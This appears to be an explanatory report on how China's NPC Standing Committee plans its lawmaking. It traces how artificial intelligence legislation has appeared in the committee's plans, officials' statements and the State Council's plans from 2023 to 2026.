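# Artificial intelligence in the legislative plans of China's National People's Congress Standing Committee

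## How China's national legislature plans its lawmaking

The National People's Congress (NPC) is China's national legislature. Its nearly 3,000 delegates meet for about a week each March. A smaller permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee (NPCSC), legislates for the rest of the year and passes most national laws. The NPCSC publishes a legislative plan for each five-year term and another for each year, and these plans sort bills into tiers by how close they are to review. Depending on the tier, a mention of artificial intelligence can mean a bill on its way to lawmakers or only an instruction to keep studying the subject.

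### Who does what

Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the full NPC makes "basic laws" on crime, civil matters, state institutions and similar matters, and the NPCSC makes the rest. The NPCSC may also revise the NPC's laws between the March sessions, as long as it respects their basic principles. The NPCSC has 175 members and usually meets for three to five days near the end of every even-numbered month, according to the *FAQs* of NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature.

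Bills almost never fail in either body. NPC Observer calls the full NPC a rubber stamp because it has never voted down an item on its agenda. The NPCSC is a little less predictable. One bill, an amendment to the Highway Law, fell short of a majority, and the NPCSC has shelved four others indefinitely. Drafts also sometimes change a good deal before the final vote. A bill under review is still almost certain to pass, so the main uncertainty is which projects will get a draft and which drafts will reach the agenda.

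The Council of Chairpersons controls the agenda. Its 16 members are the NPCSC's chairperson, vice-chairpersons and secretary-general. When the cabinet or another central organ submits a bill, the Council can schedule it, send it to a committee first, or advise the sponsor to improve it. The Council also gives final approval to the annual plans.

The Legislative Affairs Commission, a professional staff of more than 200, writes the plans. *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* (Fan, Wei and Hu, 2018) describes how the Commission gathers proposals from Party and state bodies, provincial congresses, scholars and the public. Anyone proposing a project has to argue that the law is necessary and feasible. The staff then rank the remaining proposals by urgency and readiness. A former deputy director interviewed for the paper called this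 an "iterative" process of balancing interests and gave banks as an example of a strong player.

The NPC's special committees and the State Council, China's cabinet, also do much of the drafting. The special committees each cover a field, such as finance or the environment, and write some bills themselves. One of them, the Constitution and Law Committee, has sole authority to revise any bill already on the agenda. The State Council drafts more bills than any other body. It publishes its own legislative plan each year, which the Legislation Law requires it to coordinate with the NPCSC's.

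### The five-year plan

Every NPCSC since 1993 has adopted a five-year plan. The current one came out on 7 September 2023 and covers the term that ends in March 2028. The Communist Party's central leadership must approve a five-year plan before it goes to the Council of Chairpersons. For an annual plan, the consent of the Party Group inside the NPCSC is enough, as Fan and colleagues explain.

The plan has three categories, and NPC Observer (2023) translated the test for each:

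- Category I holds 79 draft laws "for which the conditions are relatively ripe". The NPCSC plans to receive them for review during the term.
- Category II holds 51 draft laws that need work "without delay". Their sponsors are to submit them only once conditions are ripe, and the plan sets no deadline for that.
- Category III has no numbered entries, only about a dozen subject areas, among them climate change and basic labour standards. These still need research into what law, if any, to write.

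Each entry in Categories I and II is listed with the body that will submit the bill or lead its drafting. The State Council is responsible, alone or jointly, for 48 of the 79 projects in Category I. The Supreme People's Court is responsible for the law on enforcing civil judgments, and the national trade union federation for a Category II law on the industrial workforce. Category III areas are listed without a responsible body, so outsiders have no particular ministry or committee whose progress they can follow.

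The paragraph after the Category I list names no bills, but provides for the NPCSC to take up further legislation in certain broad policy areas when the Party leadership's decisions require it. NPC Observer interprets this clause as giving such legislation the same priority as Category I projects, without guaranteeing a bill in any one area. Similar language in the previous term's plan covered defence and national security, and the legislature went on to pass a fair number of laws in both fields.

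Zhao Leji, the NPCSC's chairman, has called the plan "aspirational and guiding in nature" and open to adjustment as needs change. NPC Observer's translation introduces five-year plans as mere guidelines, but its later analysis places them between binding authority and recommendation, closer to binding authority. Completion figures support the later description for Category I projects but hardly support it for Category II. Over the two previous terms, the legislature reviewed an average of about 75% of Category I projects and 25% of Category II projects, and a reviewed project does not always pass.

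Projects also move between categories from one term to the next. The 2023 plan promoted 17 unfinished projects from Category II to Category I. It demoted one, a law to promote the cultural industry, even though the Party's Central Committee had expressly called for such a law in 2014 and the public had already seen two drafts. A plan can also change mid-term. NPC Observer's archive includes two versions of the five-year plan for 2013–2018, the second from June 2015.

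### The annual plan

The annual plan turns the five-year list into a schedule. The Council of Chairpersons followed the usual sequence for the 2026 legislative work plan, approving it in principle on 24 December 2025 and revising it on 20 April 2026, according to the heading of the plan itself, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026). Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) gives 11 May as the public release date. The April revision allows the Council to take account of the NPC's March session, as a planning official explained in the National People's Congress' *NPC Standing Committee draws up legislative plans* (2023).

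| Plan | Approval in principle | Revision | Release | Returning bills | First reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9 December 2022 | 14 April | 29 May | 17 | 18 |
| 2024 | 18 December 2023 | 16 April | 8 May | 16 | 23 |
| 2025 | 13 December 2024 | 18 April | by 15 May | 14 | 23 |
| 2026 | 24 December 2025 | 20 April | 11 May | 15 | 19 |

By the time the annual plan is released, more than a third of the year has passed and some of the work is done. The 2026 plan marks three of its 15 returning bills as already passed. The NPCSC gives a partial preview in March, in its work report to the full NPC. The 2025 report named 34 bills for the year, though NPC Observer's *March 2025* (2025) warned that a few of them might turn out to be backup projects.

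Bills returning for continued review are the most likely to be reviewed as planned. Lawmakers have already examined each of them at least once, and the 2024 and 2025 plans gave a month for the next review, though the 2026 plan did not. The plans give no month for bills due for first review. The NPCSC intends to begin reviewing these within the year but often does not. Five of the 23 bills on the 2025 first-review list appeared again on the 2026 list. One of them, a revision of the law on bidding for contracts, had also been on the 2024 list.

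Backup projects (预备审议项目) come last. The NPC Standing Committee's plan for 2024, *全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划* (2024), calls for "the relevant parties" to press on with research and drafting, with review to be arranged as circumstances allow. NPC Observer (2024) describes these projects as bills that will most likely become law eventually but are unlikely to come before the Committee that year. One exception, noted in NPC Observer's *China’s National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023), is the revision of the Counterespionage Law, a backup project that was taken up early and passed in April 2023.

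Comparing the plans gives a rough idea of how often backup projects advance. The 2024 plan had 22 titled backup projects, counting the two bills on state-owned assets as one. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２５年度立法工作计划* (2025) listed three of them, the bills on national parks, maritime commerce and fisheries, as already under review, and moved nine more up to the first-review list. The other ten were still backup projects, and seven of them remained so in 2026. Projects can also move back down, as a revision of the State Compensation Law did when it rose from backup in 2024 to first review in 2025 and then returned to backup in 2026.

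All 22 had titles, and the five-year plan assigned each a lead drafter. The backup paragraph ends with a list of subject areas, such as "the fiscal and tax system", for which no bill has a name yet. The prospects of these items are harder to judge, though one advanced quickly. The 2024 plan called for research on a comprehensive law covering finance, and the 2025 plan listed the Finance Law third among the bills for first review. The bill did not get that review in 2025 and reappeared on the first-review list for 2026.

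Each annual plan also has an open clause, placed after the first-review list. Like the one in the five-year plan, it lets the NPCSC schedule unlisted bills to carry out the Party leadership's decisions in certain areas. These areas have included defence, national security and foreign-related law every year since 2024.

### From first review to a vote

A bill normally goes through three reviews, each at a separate NPCSC session, before a vote. Two reviews are enough if the parties involved broadly agree. One is enough in an emergency, or if there is broad agreement and the bill is narrow or only amends part of an existing law. Between sessions, the Legislative Affairs Commission collects comments, usually including comments from the public, and the Constitution and Law Committee issues a new draft.

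A bill on the three-review track typically passes 6 to 14 months after its first review. NPC Observer's *FAQs* give an average of about ten months, based on 51 bills passed during the previous term. The longest wait is usually between the first and second reviews, because the NPCSC's internal rules call for general agreement on the main issues before the second. These figures exclude the drafting stage, which can take years.

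Contested bills take longer. According to China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026), the NPCSC reviewed the draft property law seven times before sending it to the full NPC, and reviewed the securities law five times. If disagreement over whether a law is needed or workable delays a bill for two years, the Council of Chairpersons may end the process.

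### An example: the Law on National Development Plans

The Law on National Development Plans governs how China draws up, approves and carries out its five-year economic and social plans. The 2023 plan listed it first in Category I, with the State Council as lead drafter. The 2024 annual plan again listed it first, but only among the backup projects. The 2025 plan listed it second among the bills due for first review.

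The bill was already in progress when that plan came out. The State Council submitted it in March 2025, after its drafters consulted more than 70 central bodies and over 100 local governments. The NPCSC held the first review in April, the second in September and the third in December. The draft grew from 31 articles to 38, partly because NPCSC members wanted separate chapters on the legislature's power to approve the plans and supervise their execution.

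In December 2025, at a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping, the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership body, approved in principle a request from the NPCSC's Party Group concerning the draft. Li Hongzhong (2026), an NPCSC vice-chairperson, recounts this in *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, his explanation of the bill to the full NPC. That same month, the Constitution and Law Committee concluded that the bill had to go to the full NPC. The Constitution gives the NPC itself the power to approve national development plans, so a law on the subject counts as a basic law. The NPC adopted the law on 12 March 2026, and it took effect the same day, as Wei (2026) records in *Law on National Development Plans*, a comparison of the successive drafts.

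The law was adopted two and a half years after it was listed in the five-year plan and less than eleven months after its first review began. It had more support than most backup projects do. Xi had called for faster work on it, and NPC Observer (2024) reported as early as March 2024 that a legislative official had said the full NPC would review it at one of its three remaining sessions. The Telecommunications Law, which is listed first in Category II and also has the State Council as its lead drafter, has been a backup project in every annual plan from 2023 to 2026.

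## Where artificial intelligence appears in the plans, 2023 to 2026

Artificial intelligence appears once in the five-year plan of September 2023 and once in each annual plan from 2024 to 2026, but never as the title of a bill. In the five-year plan, it is in the open clause after the Category I list. In the annual plans, it is at the end of the backup paragraph. The wording barely changes, and all four texts use the phrase 人工智能健康发展, the "healthy development of artificial intelligence".

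### One phrase in the five-year plan

No project in Category I or II has AI in its title. The closest are an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which is the last of the 79 Category I entries, and three Category II projects on telecommunications, the digital economy and cybercrime. Category III includes "data ownership and internet governance" (数据权属和网络治理) but not AI.

The open clause covers six areas. One is 科技创新和人工智能健康发展, which NPC Observer translates as "scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The other five are comprehensive reform, regional development, defence, national security and foreign-related law.

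Within these areas, the legislature may make, modify, repeal or interpret laws, or adopt a decision, and review is to follow "at the appropriate time" (适时安排审议). Either a comprehensive AI law or a few AI provisions added to an existing law would fit this clause. Like the other areas, AI has Category I priority but no promised bill. The phrase "healthy development" leaves open whether legislation would mainly promote AI or restrict it. Some titles elsewhere in the plan are clearer about this, such as the Digital Economy Promotion Law and the Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law.

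The previous five-year plan, from 2018, listed AI as a Category III research area. NPC Observer (2023) identifies five such areas that moved up in the 2023 plan. Four became titled projects, including the Territorial Spatial Planning Law and the Social Credit Development Law, but the fifth, AI, did not.

The legislature received no AI bill during the 2018–2023 term, but Zhang Yesui, the spokesperson for the NPC's 2019 session, told reporters that the 2018 plan included AI legislation. His examples were a personal information protection law, a data security law and a revision of the law on scientific and technological progress, according to The AsiaN's *China speeds up legislation on AI* (2019), a reprint of a Global Times report. NPC Observer's *Legislation* (2023) records that all three passed before the term ended. In this official usage, "AI legislation" can mean laws without AI in their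 titles.

Bills that term also came from outside the numbered lists. Category III areas produced five, on subjects such as biosecurity and wetlands, and four passed. At least twelve new laws, including the Coast Guard Law and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed without any entry in the plan. Zhao Leji has said that unlisted projects may enter an annual plan or go promptly to review if practice requires it and conditions are ripe. An AI law could therefore still come before the current term ends, although the five-year plan does not list one.

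### From research topic to backup item

The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2019年度立法工作计划* (2019) does not mention AI. The 2020 plan listed AI, along with blockchain and gene editing, among new technologies whose legal problems deserved study. The 2021 plan called for more legislative work on AI, big data, cloud computing, internet finance and the digital economy. Both passages were in the general text about improving legislative work, not in the lists of bills.

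NPC Observer's English summary of the 2023 plan mentions no AI item. The plan had 25 backup projects, ten of them new laws, and an open clause on areas such as public health, military policy and cybersecurity governance. The Council of Chairpersons finalised it in April, five months before the five-year plan was published. The cabinet acted on AI before the Standing Committee did, and the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023) lists a draft AI law by name.

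AI entered the NPCSC's backup paragraph in 2024 and has stayed there since.

| Plan | Tier | Wording | Neighbouring items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan, September 2023 | Open clause after Category I | 科技创新和人工智能健康发展 (scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of AI) | National security; foreign-related law |
| 2023 | No mention in NPC Observer's summary | – | – |
| 2024 | Backup, without a title | 人工智能健康发展 (healthy development of AI) | A comprehensive law on finance; the fiscal and tax system; internet governance |
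| 2025 | Backup, without a title | Same | The fiscal and tax system; unlawful conduct online |
| 2026 | Backup, without a title | Same | The fiscal and tax system; agricultural support; online violence |

The usual backup instruction follows all three annual entries. It assigns the research and drafting to "the relevant parties" (有关方面) without identifying them. The five-year plan usually lists a lead drafter for a titled bill, but the open clause gives none for AI.

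Two of the items listed alongside AI in the 2024 plan, the fiscal and tax system and internet governance, are Category III areas in the five-year plan. The NPC Standing Committee also described them with the same phrase it used in Category III, 等方面的立法项目 ("legislative projects in such areas"). So the annual plans group AI with subjects that still need research, even though the five-year plan gave AI legislation a higher priority.

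The annual open clauses do not mention AI either. The 2024 clause repeated four of the six areas from the five-year plan and dropped two, regional development and the item on science and AI. The 2025 clause kept the same four. For 2026 the Standing Committee added 发展新质生产力, "developing new quality productive forces", a Party term for growth driven by advanced technology, which could cover an AI bill. Each list ends with 等, "and so on", so the Standing Committee could use the clause for AI in any of these years. But the drafters put the five-year plan's phrase about AI in the backup paragraph instead of the open clause.

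The item on the internet became more specific each year. It was "internet governance" (网络治理) in 2024, "governing unlawful conduct online" (治理网络违法行为) in 2025 and "governing online violence" (治理网络暴力) in 2026. The AI item stayed as broad as before. This may mean its drafters had not settled what a law should cover, although officials could have narrowed the subject in private without changing the public text.

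"Preliminary review" is a mistranslation of the backup tier's name, 预备审议项目. The word 预备 means to prepare or to hold in reserve, so the projects are in preparation for a possible review. "Preliminary review" sounds like the start of deliberation and is easy to confuse with 初次审议 ("first review"), the name of the tier above. For AI in 2025, the mistranslation wrongly suggests that lawmakers were about to examine a draft, which that year's plan did not schedule.

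### How often backup projects move up

Readers can follow titled backup projects from one annual plan to the next. In the table below, a project has "moved up" if the next year's plan lists it as due for first review or already under review.

| Plans compared | Titled backup projects | Moved up | Still backup | No longer listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2020 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 2020 to 2021 | 20 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
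| 2024 to 2025 | 22 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 2025 to 2026 | 22 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Half of the projects (40 of 80) moved up within a year, and the proportion was between 45% and 55% in every pair of plans. The one project that disappeared in 2026 was a revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law. NPC Observer counted 23 backup projects in 2024, apparently because it treated two paired bills on state-owned assets as separate projects. Counting that way gives 12 of 23 for each of the last two rows.

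The ten new laws on the 2023 backup list made less progress. Only two, on hazardous chemicals and on legal education for the public, had moved up in the 2024 plan. Four were still backup projects, three of them under altered titles. The other four, including the cybercrime law, had dropped off the lists. The NPCSC had adopted its new five-year plan between the 2023 and 2024 plans, which may explain some of the changes.

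A project's category in the five-year plan made little difference to whether it moved up over the last two years. Counting paired revisions together with their main bills, 14 of 26 entries from Category I moved up, compared with 8 of 17 from Category II. How long a project had already been in backup was also a poor guide. In the 2026 plan, 8 of 12 newcomers moved up, compared with 3 of 10 projects that had been in backup for at least two years. In the 2021 plan, the older projects did better, with 4 of 6 moving up compared with 5 of 14 newcomers. AI's third year in the backup paragraph is therefore weak evidence that the subject has stalled.

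Moving up to the first-review list also does not guarantee a review. Of the nine backup projects that rose to that list in 2025, the 2026 plan lists five as returning bills, which means they had their first review. A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law was still waiting for its first review. Two others, on foreign trade and villagers' committees, were no longer on the lists, presumably because they had passed.

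The ninth, the revision of the State Compensation Law, returned to backup. It had looked like a strong candidate because it is a Category I project and the Council of Chairpersons is responsible for submitting it. Since a bill with that backing can fall back a tier, the timing of an AI law would remain uncertain even if AI is later placed on the first-review list.

### What happened to other subjects without a title

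The Finance Law is the closest precedent for AI because the 2024 plan mentioned both subjects in the same sentence. Within a year, the NPC Standing Committee moved the Finance Law to the first-review list. The five-year plan has no entry for a general finance law, only for narrower projects such as the Financial Stability Law and revisions of the banking laws. So a subject mentioned without a bill title can become a scheduled bill even if it was never a numbered project.

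The 2024 wording was more definite for finance than for AI, though. The NPCSC wanted research on "a comprehensive law" (综合性法律) that would include the system of financial regulation, which described a single statute and part of its contents. For AI, the same sentence referred only to legislative projects in the area, which could mean one law, several laws or amendments to existing ones. Finance also had more explicit support later. The 2026 plan calls for faster financial legislation and puts the Finance Law, still unreviewed, at the top of the first-review list.

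The 2021 backup paragraph called for laws in areas including cybercrime prevention and the protection of the Yellow River. A Yellow River Protection Law passed before the term ended in early 2023. The cybercrime law was listed by title in the 2023 backup list and in Category II that September, but it has not appeared under that title in any annual plan since.

The Telecommunications Law has made no progress despite having a title, a numbered entry in two successive five-year plans and a lead drafter. It was in Category II of the 2018 five-year plan, but the legislature never received a bill during that term. It was a backup project in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and again in the current term. AI has no title, numbered entry or lead drafter in the NPCSC's plans.

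The record of titled projects is an imperfect guide to AI's chances. A title usually means that officials have agreed on roughly what the law will cover and who will draft it. Many titled projects also have a draft already. According to NPC Observer, 13 of the 17 projects that rose from Category II to Category I in 2023 had already had a draft open for public comment. A project with a finished draft can also advance without an entry in the five-year plan. The NPC's environmental committee reported in October 2022 that it had completed a draft law on activities in Antarctica. The project was left out of the 2023 five-year plan, but it returned as a backup item in 2025 and was under review by the time of the 2026 plan.

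Before AI could move up, someone would normally have to turn the subject into a bill with a title. Of the four untitled subjects in the 2024 backup paragraph, only finance had become a titled bill by 2026. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they give no reason to apply the one-in-two figure for titled projects to AI.

The Telecommunications Law can advance only through a telecommunications bill, but the AI item covers an area of law, so the NPCSC could act on it by adding AI provisions to other statutes. The phrase could then stay in the backup paragraph for years while the amount of national law on AI grew.

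## What legislative officials have said about an AI law

The plans do not explain why AI remains a backup item or who is drafting the legislation, but officials have partly answered both questions. An NPC committee said in its reply to a 2024 proposal that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting of an AI law. An official in the Legislative Affairs Commission's research office had argued in July 2024 for legislating in stages. The NPCSC's chairman has promised only research, and none of these officials is reported to have given a date for a bill.

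| Date | Speaker | Occasion | On AI legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2023 | Yang Heqing, Commission spokesperson | Press conference on the five-year plan | Nothing reported |
| 8 March 2024 | Zhao Leji, NPCSC chairman | Work report to the NPC | Not among the year's lawmaking plans |
| 11 July 2024 | Wang Hongyu, Commission research office | Conference on internet law | Legislate in stages, starting with existing rules |
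| 8 March 2025 | Zhao Leji | Work report to the NPC | More research on AI, the digital economy and big data |
| 25 April 2025 | Huang Haihua, Commission spokesperson | Press conference on the 2025 plan | Nothing reported |
| 23 October 2025 | Wang Xiang, Commission spokesperson | Press conference before an NPCSC session | An AI article in the Cybersecurity Law |
| 9 March 2026 | Zhao Leji | Work report to the NPC | More research on AI "and other sectors" |
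| 9 March 2026 | Xu Anbiao, NPCSC member | Newspaper interview | Level and form of legislation still need study |
| 27 May 2026 | Huang Wei, Commission deputy director | Press conference covering the 2026 plan | Nothing reported |

### The press conferences

Three Commission officials have presented a legislative plan to the press, and the published accounts of their remarks do not mention AI. SESEC (2023), a European project that follows technical standards in China, reported Yang Heqing's count of 60 new laws and 70 revisions among the 130 projects in Categories I and II of the five-year plan. SESEC chose its examples for their relevance to standards, so Yang could have mentioned AI without SESEC recording it.

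Huang Haihua named more than fifteen bills for 2025, on subjects from farmland to atomic energy, according to China Daily's *Legislative items to be unveiled, revised in 2025* (2025). Huang Wei gave a longer list a year later. According to GMT8 Press' summary, *The 2026 legislative work plan, including the drafting of financial laws* (2026), he mentioned the backup projects only as a group.

These officials spoke mainly about bills with titles, so their silence does not show that work on an AI law had stopped. But the Commission had three good opportunities to announce an AI bill and apparently did not do so.

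At Huang Wei's press conference, Liu Guixiang of the Supreme People's Court, a judge rather than a legislative official, said that courts would refine their rules on AI and data property rights over the next five years, as Xinhua's *China to Refine AI-related Legal Framework* (2026) reports. Such judicial rules guide courts in applying existing law and do not need an NPCSC vote.

Wang Xiang's press conference in October 2025 is the only one of the four at which a Commission spokesperson is reported to have discussed AI legislation. He announced that the draft amendment to the Cybersecurity Law would add one article of principle on AI safety and development. In CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025), the Commission describes the amendment's changes to legal liability as a "small incision" (小切口), a term for narrow changes aimed at particular problems. Wang's other remarks on AI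 were general. He praised its rapid development and warned that new technologies brought new cybersecurity problems, according to China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025). Neither account reports that he mentioned a separate AI law.

Lou Qinjian, the spokesperson for the NPC's 2026 session, also praised the AI industry in general terms, but his remarks do not indicate whether a bill is coming. CGTN's *Spokesperson highlights rapid growth of China's AI, high-tech sectors* (2026) covers his comments on the growth of AI and computing, including the appearance of humanoid robots at the Spring Festival Gala two years in a row.

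### The chairman's work reports

Zhao Leji's annual report to the full NPC is a better source because it covers the NPCSC's lawmaking agenda for the coming year. In *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, Zhao (2024) named 38 bills and did not include AI in that agenda. He also summarised the new five-year plan and gave the number of projects in Categories I and II, but did not mention the open clause that contains the AI item.

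AI entered the agenda a year later. Cao (2025) reported in *Lawmakers to focus on AI, other emerging fields* that the NPCSC would intensify research on legislation in emerging fields such as AI, the digital economy and big data. In *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, Zhao (2026) named only AI, promising to "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors". In the same sentence, he promised to advance lawmaking that supports new quality productive forces, a term also used in the 2026 plan's open clause.

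AI therefore became more prominent each year, but officials still committed only to research. In 2026 Zhao said the NPCSC would "formulate" or "revise" the 32 bills he named, but he used neither verb for AI, which he mentioned after all of them. The change from "intensify" in 2025 to "strengthen" in 2026 means little, since the first is a newspaper's paraphrase and the second comes from an English version of the report.

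The wording changes when a project advances, as it did with the Finance Law. Zhao did not mention a general finance law in March 2024, but by March 2025 it was among the laws the NPCSC planned to formulate. He has not yet mentioned formulating an AI law, although AI and finance entered the backup paragraph at the same time.

Three days after Zhao's 2026 report, Justice Minister He Rong used similar language, promising to "accelerate" research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

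### The committee's replies to delegates

NPC delegates can propose laws at the March session, and some have proposed an AI law. Such a proposal is called a 议案, usually translated as "bill" or "motion". State institutions have to attach a draft law to their bills, but for delegates this is only a recommendation. Limited official data suggest that about half of delegates' bills include a draft, according to NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024).

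The full NPC refers these proposals to its special committees without debating them. The committees consult the ministries concerned and report to the NPCSC towards the end of the year. Changhao (2024) notes in *January 2024*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter, that the NPC has not acted directly on a delegate's bill in decades. Delegates submitted 271 bills in 2023 alone. The committees' replies are still useful because they sometimes disclose which ministry is drafting a law and how far the drafting has progressed.

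The Education, Science, Culture and Public Health Committee answers the proposals on AI. In 2023 a group led by the delegate Fang Lan proposed a law to protect human rights, regulate AI ethics and promote international cooperation. The committee replied that State Council agencies were doing preliminary research, particularly on privacy and liability for harm. It promised to urge the agencies to draft faster, so that an AI law could enter an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe".

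The committee's next reply, to a 2024 proposal from a group led by Fang Yan, described more progress. The group had proposed an AI law with stronger protection for state secrets and measures against espionage using AI. The committee answered that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting and had produced a "framework draft" (Changhao, 2025, *February 2025*). The committee was also doing its own research and again promised to press for faster work.

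A framework draft is presumably an outline of the law's structure and main provisions. According to the same year's replies, other projects were further along. The environment ministry had completed a draft law on climate change, which the five-year plan lists only as a research area. For the Digital Economy Promotion Law, a Category II project, the Financial and Economic Affairs Committee had formed a drafting team with 18 other agencies and wanted to submit a bill "as soon as possible". The reply on AI did not mention any aim to submit a bill soon.

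The committee also seems to have ranked AI lower than its place in the five-year plan suggests. In Changhao's summary of the reply, AI is a "research project" in that plan. NPC Observer had interpreted the open clause as giving AI the same priority as Category I.

Changhao reports in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* that the replies to the 2025 proposals added nothing of substance on an AI law. Two earlier replies had each described a further stage of work, but there was no public sign of another stage. The ministry may have continued drafting in private.

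### The "motion" of June 2025

In June 2025, some English-language trackers reported that the legislature itself had proposed an AI law. Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) attributes the motion to the NPCSC, dates it to 17 June and marks it as "under deliberation". Werner's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* (2025) credits the NPC in its headline but attributes the proposal to NPC representatives in its text.

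This was a delegates' proposal, not a bill before the NPCSC. The double meaning of 议案 probably contributed to the error. A bill under deliberation in June 2025 would normally have passed already or been among the returning bills in the 2026 plan. That plan still had AI in the backup paragraph, without a title.

The proposals supported an AI law but differed on what it should contain. The 2023 group emphasised rights and ethics, and the 2024 group emphasised secrecy and espionage. According to Digital Policy Alert, the 2025 proposal would have supported innovation with state funding and favourable financial policies.

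### Why officials want to go slowly

In a July 2024 speech, Wang Hongyu made the fullest official argument for caution in regulating AI. Geopolitechs (2024), a blog on Chinese technology policy, published a summary by someone who had recorded the speech. Wang accepted that AI carried risks but argued that putting too much weight on safety could slow the technology and cause China to lose its competitive position. He said that failing to develop was the greatest insecurity. He also cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled vehicle, as a lesson in how regulation can affect an industry.

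Wang proposed three ways to legislate before or alongside a general AI law:

- Officials and courts should first interpret existing law to settle pressing questions, such as whether training a large model on copyrighted work counts as fair use.
- Local governments or the State Council should make rules for particular applications, as they had for connected vehicles.
- Where problems were urgent, the legislature should amend existing laws or pass short, targeted ones, an approach known as "small, fast and nimble" (小快灵).

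He was open to a general AI law but wanted it limited to basic issues common to the whole field and consistent with the existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, because he thought different uses of AI need different rules on risk levels, qualifications and liability. He also suggested changing the criminal law to deal with serious abuses.

Some of this has since happened. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law is an example of the third approach, and the Supreme People's Court's plan to refine its AI rules fits the first. The legislature could do much of this without passing a general law. Geopolitechs inferred from the speech that China would not enact one for at least two or three years. This forecast, which was the blog's and not Wang's, has held so far.

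The speech's authority is less certain. Geopolitechs calls Wang the director of the research office and argues that he was in effect speaking for the Commission, because it has to approve such appearances. But MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) calls him a division chief in the same office, so he may be less senior. MLex reports that he returned to the subject in a 2026 journal article, adding new priorities but largely keeping to his earlier thinking.

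Wang's point about different uses is specific and would affect how any AI law was drafted. His argument about competitiveness is a weaker reason for delay, because it counts against strict regulation but not against a law that mainly promotes the industry, such as the one delegates proposed in 2025. The NPCSC has passed similar laws in other fields, including one to promote the private sector in 2025.

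Xu Anbiao is closer to the decision because he sits on both the NPCSC and the Constitution and Law Committee. He told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a worldwide problem and had to balance regulation with protection and support for the industry. Officials often make these points, which would fit almost any timetable. But he also said that the level and form of legislation still needed study. "Level" presumably refers to the choice between a national law and rules from the State Council or local governments. If that choice was still open in March 2026, the NPCSC had not yet settled on a comprehensive AI law.

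Two others interviewed for the same article disagreed about what should come first. Li Shiliang, an NPC delegate and head of Sichuan's lawyers' association, called the current rules fragmented and wanted a higher-level law to set general principles and divide responsibilities. He Jie, a member of China's national political advisory body, preferred to let local governments experiment first, as Shenzhen did with its 2022 regulation on the AI industry.

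No official is reported to have blamed a lack of time. According to GMT8 Press, 58 of 79 Category I projects were complete by May 2026, with almost two years of the term left. Pressure from other bills might still matter.

### Formulas and firmer commitments

The most common reason officials give for waiting, that conditions are not yet ripe, is not specific to AI. In an October 2023 report published in the NPC Standing Committee's gazette, the Financial and Economic Affairs Committee applied the phrase "when conditions are ripe" (条件成熟时) to 22 projects, including laws on big data, housekeeping services and the aviation industry. The phrase does indicate that a committee sees a need for the law. For three other projects, the committee instead recommended better enforcement or changes to existing rules and policies.

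The phrase also does not always mean a long wait. The NPCSC passed one of the 22 projects, a law to promote the private economy, in 2025. Huang Haihua called that law a crucial decision by the central leadership. Support from the leadership can evidently speed up a project, so the 2023 reply on AI did not rule out fast action.

"Strengthen research" is also a stock phrase, which Changhao calls "formulaic" where it appears in the 2025 reply on a law for the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft). Regulators thought the industry was still in transition and that other countries had no mature experience to draw on, and the special committee agreed. Zhao's sentence on AI resembles the recommendation in the low-altitude case, but plans for an AI law were already further along, with a lead ministry and a framework draft.

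Officials' wording became firmer between 2023 and 2024, when the committee went from describing preliminary research to naming a lead ministry and disclosing a draft. It has not clearly become firmer since. Zhao has given AI more prominence without promising a bill, and Xu's remarks sound less settled than the committee's reply of more than a year earlier. Xu's remarks and the reply can both be accurate, because a ministry can draft an AI law before the legislature has decided whether it wants one.

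## The cabinet's plans and the AI provisions already passed

The State Council listed a draft AI law in its annual plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. In 2026 it promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI but again listed no bill. The NPCSC has passed one article on AI, in an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, and ratified an agreement to set up an international AI organisation. By early December 2026 it had not received an AI bill.

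### The draft law of 2023 and 2024

The State Council divides the bills in its plan into two groups. The first is a numbered list of bills it intends to submit to the NPCSC that year (headed 拟提请全国人大常委会审议的法律案), with a drafting body for each. The second is one long sentence that begins 预备提请 ("preparing to submit") and names no drafters. As in the NPCSC's backup tier, 预备 marks bills that may not reach lawmakers within the year.

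The State Council's 2023 plan, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 6 June, had 17 bills in its first group and 34 in its second. It listed the "draft artificial intelligence law" (人工智能法草案) 25th in the second group.

Several news reports missed the difference. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the draft would go to the NPCSC for review that year. Feng (2023), in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, counted "more than 50 measures up for review", apparently by adding the 17 and the 34. Feng also expected a draft to be ready for lawmakers within the year. Caixin Global's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) was more careful and described China as "considering drafting" a law.

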